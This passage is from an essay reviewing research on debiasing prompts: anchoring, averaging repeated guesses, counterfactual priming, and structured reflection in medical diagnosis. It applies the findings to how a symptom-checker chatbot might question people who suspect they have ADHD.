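The gap was significantly smaller among students who gave an opposing reason than among those who gave none. Giving an agreeing reason made no significant difference, presumably because students had already thought of one. In another experiment, students estimated the chance that a Republican would win the 1996 presidential election, and the anchor was the last two digits of their social security number. An anchor 10 points higher raised the estimate by about 3 points among students who gave no reason or an agreeing one, and by about 1 point among those who gave an opposing reason.

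Regrouping the German election forecasts in the same way shows where the studies differ. The gap was 0.76 without arguments, but it would be 0.89 + 0.67 = 1.56 for students whose arguments agreed with the number they had seen and −0.26 − 0.12 = −0.38 for those whose arguments opposed it. So in Germany, agreeing arguments doubled the gap and opposing arguments reversed it. One possible reason is that the German students had to find three arguments and the Americans only one. People may already have one agreeing reason in mind, but they probably have to come up with a third. If so, a chatbot that asks for one example of a lapse would do little harm, but one that keeps asking for more could raise the rating.

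Chapman and Johnson also recorded what people looked at. Twenty-four students set a rent for an apartment after comparing it with a much better or much worse one, on a screen that revealed one feature at a time. They spent longer on the best feature of the apartment they were pricing if the other apartment was good, and longer on its worst feature if the other was bad. Asking them to name the feature on which the two apartments differed most reversed this pattern and reduced the anchor's effect on the rent to about a quarter of its original size. This supports the content account, since the question changed which facts people examined without making them examine more.

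Timing may matter too. In another experiment, students listed things they did that improved or threatened their own health, and later estimated how many Americans would die of heart disease or cancer. The anchor influenced them more than it influenced students who had listed things related to crime. A parallel test with a question about crime found a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant. Chapman and Johnson suggest that the health lists gave students more material to select from under the anchor's influence. Asking about good and bad days before people see the posts might therefore make the posts influence them more, even if asking afterward helps.

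### Rating a supplier

Most symptom scales ask people to choose a point from "never" to "very often", which is more like grading than guessing a price. Wong (2024) studied grading in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*. In the main experiment, 406 people with experience of evaluating suppliers saw an invented company's cost score from the previous year, which was either 8 or 2. They then rated the company from 1 to 9 on cost, quality, service and delivery. A third of them gave two reasons why the old score was too high or too low.

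After the high score, giving reasons why it might be wrong lowered the cost and quality ratings by about a third of a standard deviation each, and reduced the stated chance of using the supplier again from 73.5% to 68.2%. It made no clear difference to the service or delivery ratings. After the low score, giving reasons did not significantly raise any of these measures. Wong concludes that giving reasons works against high anchors but not low ones. However, the significant results come from one-sided tests, and their p-values would be between 0.05 and 0.08 with the usual two-sided test.

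As with the chatbots, the comparison that matters is the gap between the high and low anchors, which testing each group separately does not measure. People who had seen the low score became more willing to use the supplier again after giving reasons (65.9%, compared with 60.1%). The gap between the anchors shrank from 13.4 points to 2.3, a reduction of about 2.4 standard errors by a rough calculation from the published figures. The gap in the quality ratings disappeared. These are two of five measures, so the results may be partly luck, but they suggest that the prompt reduced the effect of both anchors and that the study was too small to detect this in each group separately.

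Another third of the participants imagined the best and the worst possible supplier before they saw the old score. This raised every rating after the low score but did not lower any after the high one. Wong chose the exercise because of a rival theory of anchoring, which holds that a number changes how people use the scale, not what they remember. If a post about someone who loses concentration every few minutes changes what "often" means to the reader, recalling afternoons when they concentrated well may not restore the earlier meaning. Describing what each point on the scale means might work better.

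### Guessing twice

A prompt can also produce a second answer to average with the first. Suppose the ADHD reader had 20 lapses last week and guesses 26. Asked to guess again, the reader says 16. The first guess is 6 too high and the second is 4 too low, so the errors mostly cancel out and the average, 21, is only 1 too high. If the second guess had also been too high, at 24, the average would have been 25, which is still 5 too high.

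Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, worked out when this is better than keeping the first guess. If the first guess is too high by e₁ and the second is off by e₂, the average has the smaller error whenever

−3e₁ < e₂ < e₁.

The second guess can therefore be almost three times as wrong as the first and still improve the average, provided it is wrong in the other direction. For a first guess of 26, any second guess between 2 and 26 improves the average. The range shrinks as the first guess gets better. For a first guess of 22, it is only 14 to 22, and averaging in a second guess of 10 would double the error from 2 to 4.

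Herzog and Hertwig asked 50 students to estimate the dates of 40 historical events. They then asked the students to assume that each estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and estimate again. Unlike an absence question, this prompt does not indicate which way to change the answer. Averaging each student's two estimates reduced the error by 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for 51 students who guessed again without the prompt. Averaging with another student's estimate would have reduced it by 7.1%. Twelve of the 50 students became less accurate.

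The advantage over simply guessing again may come from how Herzog and Hertwig measured it. They took each student's median gain over the 40 events. White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, noticed that students without the prompt repeated their first date 20% of the time, while students with it almost never did. A repeated date gives a gain of zero, and the median gain was zero for 29 of the 51 students without the prompt. When White and Antonakis instead compared each student's typical error before and after averaging the two dates, it fell by 5.1 years in both groups, from about 131 years to about 126.

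Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, accept that the advantage depends on the measure. They argue that people's reluctance to change an answer is real and belongs in the comparison. Their argument is reasonable, but it suggests that the prompt helped by making people change their answers, and it leaves little evidence that the reasons people gave mattered.

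### Answering as someone who disagrees

A different prompt asks people to picture a friend whose opinions differ greatly from theirs and to answer as that friend would. *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates* (Van de Calseyde and Efendić, 2022) reported that this made the average of people's first and second guesses more accurate in five experiments with 6,425 people. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'*, imagining a friend who usually agrees did no better than a plain second guess.

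Fiechter (2024), in *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models*, reanalyzed the data and called the benefit illusory. The original analysis did not allow for the prompt helping on some questions but not others. With only 6 to 12 questions per experiment, a few favorable ones could have produced the overall result.

In *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* (2025), Van de Calseyde and Efendić responded with three larger experiments, two of which used 120 questions each. This time, they told people making a plain second guess not to repeat their first answer, which should reduce the problem that White and Antonakis found. When people imagined the disagreeing friend, their two guesses fell on opposite sides of the truth 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 18% to 22% for a plain second guess. But overall accuracy clearly improved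 in only one of the three experiments.

The benefit depended on how far off people's first guesses were. In the two larger experiments, answering as a disagreeing friend worked better than a plain second guess on 42 of the 60 hardest questions but only 20 of the 60 easiest. In the third, where the researchers had classified the questions in advance, it worked better on 13 of 15 hard questions and 5 of 15 easy ones. This fits Herzog and Hertwig's formula, since a second guess far from the first is likely to overshoot when the first was nearly right. The prompt is therefore most useful to people who are badly wrong, but they usually don't know it. Van de Calseyde and Efendić suggest looking for clues such as low confidence or slow answers.

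Asking people to answer as a disagreeing friend would carries an extra risk when a symptom is rare or constant. In an earlier poster, *Taking a disagreeing perspective improves the accuracy of inner crowds* (2020), the same researchers reported that this method did much worse when the true answer was near either end of the scale. The correct rating for someone who almost never loses concentration is at the bottom of a symptom scale, so a very different second answer can only be too high. For someone who loses concentration constantly, it can only be too low.

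Other researchers have looked for gentler ways to obtain a second guess. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* tests Fermi estimation, which breaks a hard quantity into parts that are easier to guess. The ADHD reader could estimate the number of meetings in a week and then the share in which they drifted off. Waiting also helps, because people partly forget their first answer and the facts behind it. For someone who has just read five posts, a second rating a week later might also help because the posts have faded from memory.

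Averaging the ratings a reader gives before and after an absence question could also make the question safer. Suppose the question lowers a reader's rating by 4 points. If the first rating was 4 points too high, the average is still 2 points too high, so averaging loses half the benefit. If the first rating was accurate, the average is 2 points too low instead of 4. A symptom checker that cannot distinguish these two readers could record both ratings and use the average. Averaging would not remove a bias that affects both ratings equally, such as a belief that any lapse is a symptom.

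## Whether counterfactual thinking carries over to other judgments

Zhang and colleagues wrote that counterfactuals "disrupt heuristic thinking", which is a broader claim than their chatbot needed. If it is true in general, a prompt for the ADHD reader would not have to mention concentration, because any thought about what might have been, even about a stranger, should make the reader's next judgment less biased. Psychologists have tested this idea since 2000, mostly with a short story about a near miss. The story helped people with some tasks and hindered them with others, and there is little independent evidence that these effects are real.

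### A near miss at a rock concert

In the story, Jane is at a rock concert with open seating. She moves to a seat with a better view, and the announcer then gives a trip to Hawaii to whoever is in the winning seat. In one version Jane's new seat wins, and in another the seat she just left wins. Both versions tend to make readers think about what almost happened instead. In the control versions, Jane wins or loses without having moved. Participants consider what Jane might be thinking, then start an unrelated task.

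Galinsky, Moskowitz and Skurnik (2000), in *Counterfactuals as Self-Generated Primes*, followed the story with a description of Donald, who has kayaked down rapids and piloted a jet-powered boat without knowing much about boats. Jane's near misses made Donald seem more reckless than the control stories did, whether her move was lucky or unlucky. The description mentions that Donald has risked injury and death, so people who were already thinking about what might have happened to Jane apparently imagined the accidents Donald could have had. When the researchers removed the dangers from the description, the near misses made him seem more adventurous.

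Neither shift was an improvement, because there is no correct answer about Donald. The story made people consider alternatives, but the description determined which ones. A reader with ADHD in the same frame of mind might imagine a different explanation for a missed deadline, or losing their job over it.

In *Counterfactuals as behavioral primes*, Galinsky and Moskowitz (2000) used tasks with clearer standards. In one, people had to fix a candle to a wall without dripping wax, using only matches and a box of tacks. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. People who had read about a near miss were more likely to find this solution.

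In another task, people chose 12 interview questions from a list of 25 to find out whether someone was an extrovert. Ten on the list suited an extrovert ("What do you like about parties?"), ten suited an introvert ("What factors make it hard for you to open up to people?") and five suited neither. After a near miss, people chose more of the introvert questions and fewer of the extrovert ones. Galinsky and Moskowitz count this as a reduction in confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits one's hypothesis. But even an outgoing person could answer the question about opening up. The experiment measured which questions people chose, not whether they would have judged the interviewee correctly.

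After the near-miss story, fewer people solved a logic puzzle called the Wason card selection task. In this task, participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and a rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. They must turn over only the cards that could show whether the rule is true. The right choice is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. The 4 cannot break it, whatever is on its back. After the story, people more often chose both the 7 and the 4. They considered more possibilities, as if they were also testing the reverse rule, that every even number has a vowel behind it. This does not fit the switch account well, since a story that simply made people think more carefully should have helped with logic.

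### The races without engine trouble

Kray and Galinsky (2003), in *The debiasing effect of counterfactual mind-sets*, studied groups working on a case based on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a launch in cold weather. The researchers disguised the shuttle data as a motor-racing team's records. Each group had to decide whether to race on a very cold day, using a chart that showed temperatures only for races in which the engine had failed. Those temperatures show no clear pattern, and the danger of cold becomes apparent only when a group asks about the races without a failure.

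Groups that had read about a near miss were more likely to decide, correctly, not to race. They also had more counterfactual thoughts about the story, and the number of these thoughts predicted how much they searched for evidence against racing. This carry-over experiment is the most relevant to asking when a symptom does not occur, because the groups lacked information about the occasions when the problem did not occur.

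Groups also shared information better after reading a story about a near miss. In Galinsky and Kray (2004), *Thinking about what might have been*, groups of three discussed a murder mystery in which members held different clues. Groups that had read the story discussed more of the clues that only some members had, and more often identified the right suspect. But people usually use symptom checkers alone, and in another study that year, Liljenquist, Galinsky and Kray found that groups did better when they read the story together than when each member read it alone.

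### From sitcoms to basketball

Hirt, Kardes and Markman (2004), in *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives*, tested whether naming possible winners of one contest changes predictions about another. They analyzed the answers of 228 students who considered themselves knowledgeable about basketball. Most of the students first explained why the Portland Trail Blazers might win their division. Some then considered a football championship or a vote for the best television sitcom, each with 15 contenders and a stated favorite. These students named either two or eight contenders besides the favorite that had a real chance of winning, then estimated Portland's chance in basketball.

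Students low in "need for structure", who were fairly comfortable with disorder and ambiguity, gave Portland's basketball team a lower chance after naming two alternatives than after naming eight, whether the alternatives were football teams or sitcoms. Among students high in need for structure, the number of alternatives made no significant difference to the basketball estimate. Someone who badly wants a definite diagnosis may be more like the second group.

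The main weakness of this test is that it compared naming two alternatives with naming eight, but not with naming none, so naming two might have lowered the estimates, or struggling to name eight might have raised them. The explanation also depends on the ease-of-retrieval effect, which has replicated poorly.

Other students explained a second basketball result instead, and even these prompts, which were on the right subject, sometimes overcorrected or increased the bias. Explaining why the Los Angeles Lakers, a strong rival, might win brought the average estimate for Portland back to roughly the control group's level, but students low in need for structure ended up significantly below that level. Explaining why the Los Angeles Clippers, a consistently awful team, might win made students significantly more confident in Portland than explaining only a Portland win did. In Hirt and Markman's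 earlier baseball study, explaining a win by the hopeless Marlins had merely failed to help.

### Better at connecting, worse at inventing

In *Thinking Within the Box*, Kray, Galinsky and Wong (2006) try to explain why near misses help with some tasks and not others. They argue that a counterfactual thought links an event to its consequences, so people who have just had one keep looking for connections among the information in front of them. This should help them reason from given facts but make it harder to think of something new.

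The researchers tested this with three different tasks. Some students answered law-school admission questions, such as using a set of rules to work out who can sit next to whom at a dinner party. Others drew an animal from a planet very unlike Earth, and coders counted its unusual sensory features, such as a third eye. A third group invented names for pastas, nuclear elements and painkillers after seeing six examples of each and being told not to copy them. The researchers counted the names whose endings differed from those in the examples.

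| Task | Students | Average after a near miss | Average after a control story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-school questions, score adjusted for guessing | 135 | 7.92 | 6.09 |
| Unusual sensory features of the alien animal | 93 | 1.11 | 1.69 |
| Product names with new endings | 29 | 1.26 | 2.70 |

One group among the 135 students took the law-school test without reading any story and averaged 5.95. So the near miss seems to have raised scores, and the control story did not lower them. Students who read about a near miss did not attempt more questions than the others, which suggests that they reasoned better rather than doing more. In a separate experiment with 65 students, a near miss made people feel more analytic but did not change their mood.

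The product-name result is a reason for caution in designing a symptom checker. After a near miss, the students stuck more closely to the examples, although they knew they were supposed to avoid them. The ADHD reader also has vivid examples in mind from the five posts and needs to remember things unlike them. Counterfactual thinking might keep the reader's search of memory closer to the posts. However, Kray and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which counterfactual thinking helped people distinguish strong arguments from weak ones, which is useful when reading persuasive posts.

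### How "if only" can make an outcome seem inevitable

Roese and Maniar found in 1997 that counterfactual thoughts strengthened football fans' sense that they had known the result all along, although listing other possible outcomes is supposed to reduce this hindsight bias. Markman and Dyczewski, in *Mental Simulation*, also conclude that looking back at what might have been can increase the bias.

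The reason is that an "if only" thought usually contains a causal explanation. Suppose a team loses by a point and a fan thinks, "If only the kicker hadn't missed, we would have won." The fan is treating the miss as the cause of the defeat. Given the miss, the defeat seems inevitable, and a fan who remembers the kicker looking nervous may feel that the defeat was obvious beforehand. Petrocelli, Seta and colleagues (2012) add in *If only I could stop generating counterfactual thoughts* that when such thoughts come easily, people are more likely to falsely remember seeing the causal link before they knew the outcome.

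By contrast, "These teams were so evenly matched that either could have won" suggests that the known facts left the result open. Asking how things might have gone differently can produce either kind of thought, and someone who already suspects ADHD may well answer with an "if only" thought that blames the disorder.

"If only" thoughts can also distort people's sense of how often things happen. Most people believe they should stick with their first answer on a multiple-choice test, although most changes are from wrong to right. *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (2005) attributes this belief partly to regret. Changing a right answer prompts more "if only" thoughts than sticking with a wrong one, so people presumably remember those occasions better. In this case, counterfactual thinking strengthens the availability heuristic rather than counteracting it.

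Petrocelli and colleagues found that "if only" thoughts can also interfere with learning. In their first study, 41 students took a practice exam in four subjects, saw which answers were wrong and wrote down their first thought about each question. They could then study before a final exam. Students improved only in subjects where they had not had an "if only" thought. They also spent less extra time studying the subjects where they had, 38 seconds in total compared with 117 for the rest. Part of this difference is expected, because students averaged only 1.41 such thoughts across the four subjects. By a rough calculation, students who divided their time equally would have spent at most about 55 seconds on the subjects with "if only" thoughts.

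The second study is stronger because the researchers randomly assigned 57 students to one of two instructions. After each wrong answer, one group wrote how they might have got it right, and the other wrote whatever came to mind. The first group chose to study for 136 seconds beyond the required five minutes, compared with 183 for the second. Only the second group's scores improved significantly, and the groups' improvements differed significantly.

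Other experiments have found the opposite. *Counterfactual thinking and decision making* (Roese, 1999) describes people who did better on a second set of anagrams after considering how the first might have gone differently, and student pilots who landed more successfully in a simulator. The results may differ because some "if only" thoughts identify something to practice, while others serve as excuses. A student in the exam study wrote, "Shoulda read the question more carefully", which gives no reason to study the subject. Someone with a real attention problem might likewise think, "I would have remembered if I had written it down", and not count that lapse.

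### How far the carry-over results can be trusted

Most of the near-miss experiments come from a small circle of collaborators, and some had few participants. The product-name study had 29, which gave it only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect as large as the one on the law-school questions. Its result was only just significant (p ≈ 0.04), as was the result of the alien-animal study (p ≈ 0.03). When small studies repeatedly reach significance by narrow margins, there may well be unpublished ones that did not reach it. In the alien-animal study, the near misses also did little to make people think counterfactually. Students who read one listed 1.32 counterfactual thoughts on average, compared with 0.94 among those who read a control story.

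The experiments belong to research on priming, in which a brief experience influences a later, apparently unrelated response. Much of that research has replicated poorly. In a well-known example, people walked more slowly after working with words associated with old age. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) describes how Doyen and colleagues tested whether the experimenters' expectations could have produced this result, by leading some experimenters to expect slower walking and others faster. The words slowed people down only when the experimenters expected slower walking.

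That flaw is less likely to explain the near-miss results, because participants often received the story and the task in the same questionnaire packet. Thinking through a story also influences people more than seeing a few words does. Still, the walking study shows that a famous priming result may have a different explanation from the one it appears to have.

*What Almost Happened?* (Lu and Ganea, 2025) appears to be the closest thing to an independent replication. In this study, 90 children aged six and eight heard four stories, and two thirds of the children heard versions with near misses. The children then had to help a cartoon bear reach a honeycomb in a tree. The solution was to turn over a box of blocks and stack the blocks on top, which, like the candle problem, requires using a container as a support.

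| Age | Solved it after near misses | Solved it after control stories |
|---|---|---|
| Six | 41% | 20% |
| Eight | 57% | 67% |

Neither difference is significant, and across both ages the figures are 49% and 43%. In a second task, six-year-olds who had heard near misses thought of about 1.5 new uses for each object, such as a brick or a spoon, compared with 0.9 for those who had not. Eight-year-olds showed no such benefit. With only 15 children of each age per group, the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and results from children may not apply to adults. The six-year-olds' improvement also doesn't fit well with Kray and colleagues' finding that near misses make invention harder.

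### Asking about the judgment itself

Asking when a symptom does not occur does not rely on counterfactual thinking carrying over to other judgments. The racing teams needed to know how cold it had been when the engine did not fail, and someone could have asked them that instead of telling them the story about Jane. Doubts about the near-miss experiments are therefore not evidence against the question. But those experiments don't support it either, even if their results are sound, because a story that improves one kind of reasoning and worsens another does not disrupt heuristics in general.

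A designer should therefore ask about each symptom, as Zhang and colleagues' chatbot did, rather than expect one question at the start to improve every later answer. Researchers could test this by having a chatbot ask the absence question about a random half of the symptoms a person reports. If the question works by bringing particular memories to mind, it should mainly change the ratings of the symptoms it mentions. If the other ratings change just as much, the question must have a broader effect, such as making people stricter about what counts as a symptom.

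## What happens when clinicians are asked what does not fit

Doctors use similar questions to avoid wrong diagnoses. "What else could it be?" is a consider-an-alternative prompt, and "What doesn't fit?" is a consider-the-opposite prompt. "Which expected finding is missing?" is closest to an absence question, but it concerns signs the disease should have produced, not times when a symptom goes away. Judgments are also easier to check in medicine than in research on symptom ratings, because researchers can write a case with a known diagnosis and see whether doctors find it. In these experiments, working through such questions in a set order has often made trained doctors somewhat more accurate, while general warnings about bias have had little effect.

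### A worksheet for doubting a diagnosis

The most thoroughly tested method is structured reflection, which combines all three questions. *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which doctors read a case and write down the most likely diagnosis. They then list the findings that support it, the findings that count against it, and the findings that are missing but would be expected if it were right. They do the same for each alternative and rate how likely each diagnosis is. Finally, they pick out the "discriminating features", findings that point strongly to only one of the diagnoses.

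Suppose a patient has had diarrhea for three months, with weight loss, anemia and an itchy, blistering rash on the elbows. The doctor saw someone with inflammatory bowel disease yesterday and immediately thinks of it again. A simplified worksheet for this invented case might look like this:

| | Inflammatory bowel disease | Celiac disease | *C. difficile* infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings for | Diarrhea, weight loss, anemia | Diarrhea, weight loss, anemia, rash | Diarrhea |
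| Findings against | Rash is not typical | None | Three months is unusually long |
| Expected but absent | Blood in the stool, signs of inflammation in blood tests | None | Recent antibiotics, fever |

All three diseases explain the diarrhea, so a doctor who looked only for supporting evidence could accept any of them. The rash and the missing findings favor celiac disease. But a doctor must know that this infection usually follows antibiotic use to notice that the patient has not taken antibiotics and see why that matters.

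### Errors after a similar case

In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Sílvia Mamede and colleagues tested whether reflection could correct errors caused by a recent case. First, 36 residents (doctors in specialist training) at a Rotterdam hospital judged suggested diagnoses for six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but had different correct diagnoses. Finally, they diagnosed those four again using structured reflection. The table shows their average scores out of 4.

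| Residents | Cases unlike earlier ones | Cases like earlier ones | Same cases after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| Second year | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |

Second-year residents did worse on the cases that resembled earlier ones, as availability bias would predict, and reflection made up most of the difference. But first-year residents did better on those cases, and reflection still raised their scores. Reflection therefore seems to have improved diagnosis in general, whether or not there was a bias to correct.

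A later experiment is the closest medical parallel to reading posts about ADHD. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* (2014), Henk Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues had 38 residents read the Wikipedia entry on one of two diseases. Six hours later, in what seemed to be an unrelated study, the residents diagnosed cases that superficially resembled one disease or the other. Their diagnostic accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.56 when they had read about the similar-looking disease and 0.70 when they had not. Reflection raised the 0.56 to 0.71.

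In both experiments, residents reflected on cases they had already diagnosed, and no comparison group diagnosed the cases again without reflecting. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from making a second attempt. The bias itself is also hard to reproduce. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* describes an attempt to induce it in 117 residents that used Mamede's method and had no significant effect. According to *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias*, Li and colleagues also found that reflection could not always correct misdiagnoses caused by availability bias in cases of dengue fever.

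Reflection also takes time. In an editorial quoted in Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), Steven Pauker and John Wong argue that doctors must reflect selectively, but still have no way to tell when a heuristic has become a bias. Designers of symptom checkers also have no way to tell when reflection is needed.

### Warning doctors about bias

A cognitive forcing strategy is a rule that makes doctors stop and check in situations where errors are common. For example, a doctor who finds one fracture on a hand X-ray should look for a second. Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician who has catalogued 32 biases that might affect diagnosis, proposed teaching novices to monitor their own thinking and use such strategies.

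Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues reported a test of this proposal in 2014, in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*. They compared 145 Canadian medical students who attended a 90-minute seminar with 46 who did not. The seminar covered the errors of stopping the search after finding one diagnosis and of choosing a common diagnosis over a correct but uncommon one. The students took an exam at the end of their four-week emergency medicine placement.

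When a case had two correct diagnoses, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for the second. When there was only one, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others wrongly reported a second. In each group, 45% found the uncommon diagnoses. None of the differences between the groups was significant. Students suggested further diagnoses at least as often when there was nothing more to find, so encouraging them to keep looking would not have been enough.

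The trial was not randomized, and it could reliably detect only improvements of about 20 percentage points. Students also took the exam more than three weeks after the seminar and may have forgotten some of it by then. But prompts used during diagnosis have also failed. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested a mnemonic tool, "SLOW", that doctors used while working on cases designed to induce bias. *Diagnostic Reboot* reports that it made no difference to accuracy.

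Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, describe several other trials in which researchers encouraged doctors to slow down. In one, residents took longer but were no more accurate. This result counts against the switch account, on which more deliberate thinking should itself reduce errors, and makes extra time a less likely explanation for the benefits of structured reflection.

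The time people choose to take is harder to interpret. The 117 residents spent an average of 115 seconds on cases they diagnosed correctly and 129 seconds on those they got wrong, perhaps because easy cases are quicker. In a 2026 study of medical students, *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback*, those who diagnosed a case correctly had spent more time on the patient's history and physical examination. Time spent on such specific evidence may matter more than total time.

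Training people about bias has sometimes worked. Hartigan and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which Jenkins taught mental health professionals about errors in judgment and ways to avoid them. The trained group then diagnosed written cases of possible bipolar disorder in children more accurately. The cases tested for specific errors clinicians can make in this diagnosis, so the training may have been more relevant than a general seminar on bias.

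### What the reviews found

*Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* (Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth, 2019) reviewed 44 studies with 4,380 medical professionals. Guided reflection improved diagnosis by an average of 0.38 standard deviations (95% interval 0.23 to 0.52). If scores follow a normal curve, the average doctor who reflects would outscore about 65% of those who don't. The researchers could not calculate an average effect for any other method, including workshops on bias, because of problems with the other studies.

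*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and colleagues, 2022), a later meta-analysis of 29 studies of tools that doctors could use while diagnosing patients, found a smaller benefit. The results varied widely, partly because three studies had trained people to use the tool beforehand. Without those three, the average benefit was 0.20 standard deviations (95% interval 0.10 to 0.29), which would put the average user ahead of about 58% of non-users. Earlier estimates had combined workplace tools with educational methods, which may explain some of the difference.

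Both averages come mainly from tests with written cases, which usually contain everything needed for the diagnosis. In a clinic, a doctor who doesn't think of celiac disease may never ask about the rash.

### Biased thinking or missing knowledge

Researchers disagree about why doctors make these errors. Croskerry and others mainly blame biased thinking. They think doctors often have the knowledge they need but accept a first impression without checking it, so doctors should learn to recognize risky situations and override their intuitions. Ginsburg (2025) still teaches new emergency doctors, in the lecture *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, that most medical errors are errors of thinking rather than knowledge.

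Geoffrey Norman, who worked with Sherbino on the seminar trial, puts more weight on gaps in knowledge. He and his colleagues argue that deliberate thinking can also produce errors and can't supply facts a doctor never learned. If they are right, asking which expected finding is missing should help only people who know which findings to expect.

One argument for the first view comes from a review of 100 diagnostic errors in academic hospitals, which attributed only about 3% to lack of knowledge. But reviewers know how each case ended, so their judgments are prone to hindsight bias. In another study, experts found twice as many biases in a doctor's work when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong, although the work was otherwise identical. A gap in knowledge can also look like faulty thinking. A doctor who doesn't know that celiac disease can cause a rash may seem to have ignored the rash.

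In their 2020 trial, Mamede and colleagues taught the relevant facts in advance. Ninety-one residents in Brazil spent two hours on worksheets about diseases that cause either chronic diarrhea or jaundice, then compared their answers with experts' answers. A week later, they judged a suggested diagnosis for a case of inflammatory bowel disease or hepatitis. They then diagnosed three cases that resembled each disease but had other causes, without any instruction to reflect. The table regroups their average scores, from 0 to 1, by the diseases they had studied.

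| | Had just seen a similar case | Had not just seen a similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Had studied these diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Had studied the other diseases | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Among residents who had just seen a similar case, those with the relevant training scored 0.16 higher (95% interval 0.05 to 0.27). Mamede and colleagues concluded that the training had counteracted availability bias.

The trial gives stronger evidence that knowledge helped than that it counteracted a bias. Every resident, including those Mamede and colleagues call "non-immunised", had studied one of the two groups of diseases. Training on the relevant diseases raised scores by 0.16 after a similar case and by 0.05 otherwise. The published test for the overall benefit of training was significant (p = 0.02), but the test for the extra benefit after a similar case was not (p = 0.17).

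Redelmeier and Ng, in *Approach to making the availability heuristic less available*, also question whether the training removed the bias. They suggest that it may have made the cases easier, so that a bias would matter less. They add that doctors would need separate training for each condition and that errors remained common after training.

In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) had 62 Dutch medical residents diagnose eight cases, four of which resembled cases they had just seen. To test their knowledge, the researchers then gave them up to two seconds to decide whether each of a series of findings belonged to a particular disease. On the four similar-looking cases, residents with better knowledge of distinguishing features wrongly repeated an earlier diagnosis 0.35 times on average, compared with 0.97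 for the others. Both groups took about 80 seconds per case, so longer deliberation doesn't explain the difference. However, the researchers measured knowledge without experimentally varying it, so the more knowledgeable residents may have differed in other ways.

The knowledge view also predicts that reflection helps students less than it helps residents. Hartigan and colleagues describe an experiment by Mamede in which deliberate analysis improved residents' diagnoses of complex cases but made students less accurate.

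In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) randomly assigned 186 students to diagnose four cases by first impression or by structured reflection with either two or six alternative diagnoses.

| Method | Correct first diagnosis | Correct diagnosis among those considered | Correct final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First impression | 47% | 47% | 47% |
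| Reflection, two alternatives | 49% | 70% | 42% |
| Reflection, six alternatives | 45% | 72% | 41% |

The differences in final accuracy were not significant. Students who reflected had usually thought of the right diagnosis but often didn't choose it. Of the 70 diagnoses they changed, 30 went from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. Asking "What else could it be?" had produced good alternatives, but the students could not reliably tell which one fitted best.

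Lambe and colleagues also looked for the backfire effect that Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker had reported, in which struggling to think of alternatives strengthens the original belief. Students asked for six alternatives were no more confident than those asked for two. But the first group produced only three on average and the second 1.9, so the comparison was weaker than intended.

People assessing their own symptoms know even less medicine than these students, but they can still say when a symptom does not occur, because that question is about their own lives. "Which signs of ADHD would you expect to have but don't?" is harder to answer, since many people don't know that the diagnosis requires symptoms in childhood. A chatbot that asked the second question would need to explain which signs to look for.

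### When the first diagnosis feels certain

Giving doctors a list of possible diagnoses can also make up for missing knowledge. In three earlier studies, Olga Kostopoulou and colleagues found that such a list improved accuracy if doctors saw it at the start of a consultation. As described above, naming more alternatives also made doctors judge the original diagnoses less likely.

In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (2022), Kourtidis, Nurek, Kostopoulou and colleagues tried to find out why the lists worked. They expected the lists to make doctors less certain and more willing to look for further evidence. In one experiment, 248 family doctors in England gave a first diagnosis for each of two cases and could then ask for up to seven more pieces of information. For the second case only, they saw a list of 12 possible diagnoses before asking.

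The list had no clear effect on how much information the doctors requested or how often they changed their minds. But when they had seen the list, they rated the information as more supportive of their first diagnosis (5.8 out of 10, compared with 5.5), although the researchers had designed the information to be neutral. The list always came with the second case, so practice or tiredness may have contributed to the difference. Across the team's experiments, doctors who saw their own diagnosis on a list tended to become more certain of it and look for less information, as if the list confirmed it. A symptom checker that lists ADHD as a possible explanation might similarly reassure someone who already suspects it.

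The doctors' initial confidence mattered more consistently. For each additional point of confidence on a 10-point scale, doctors requested about 8% fewer pieces of information, and their odds of changing the diagnosis were about 32% lower. A prompt may therefore influence the most confident people least. That is a problem only when they are wrong, and the neutral information gave most doctors little reason to change their minds.

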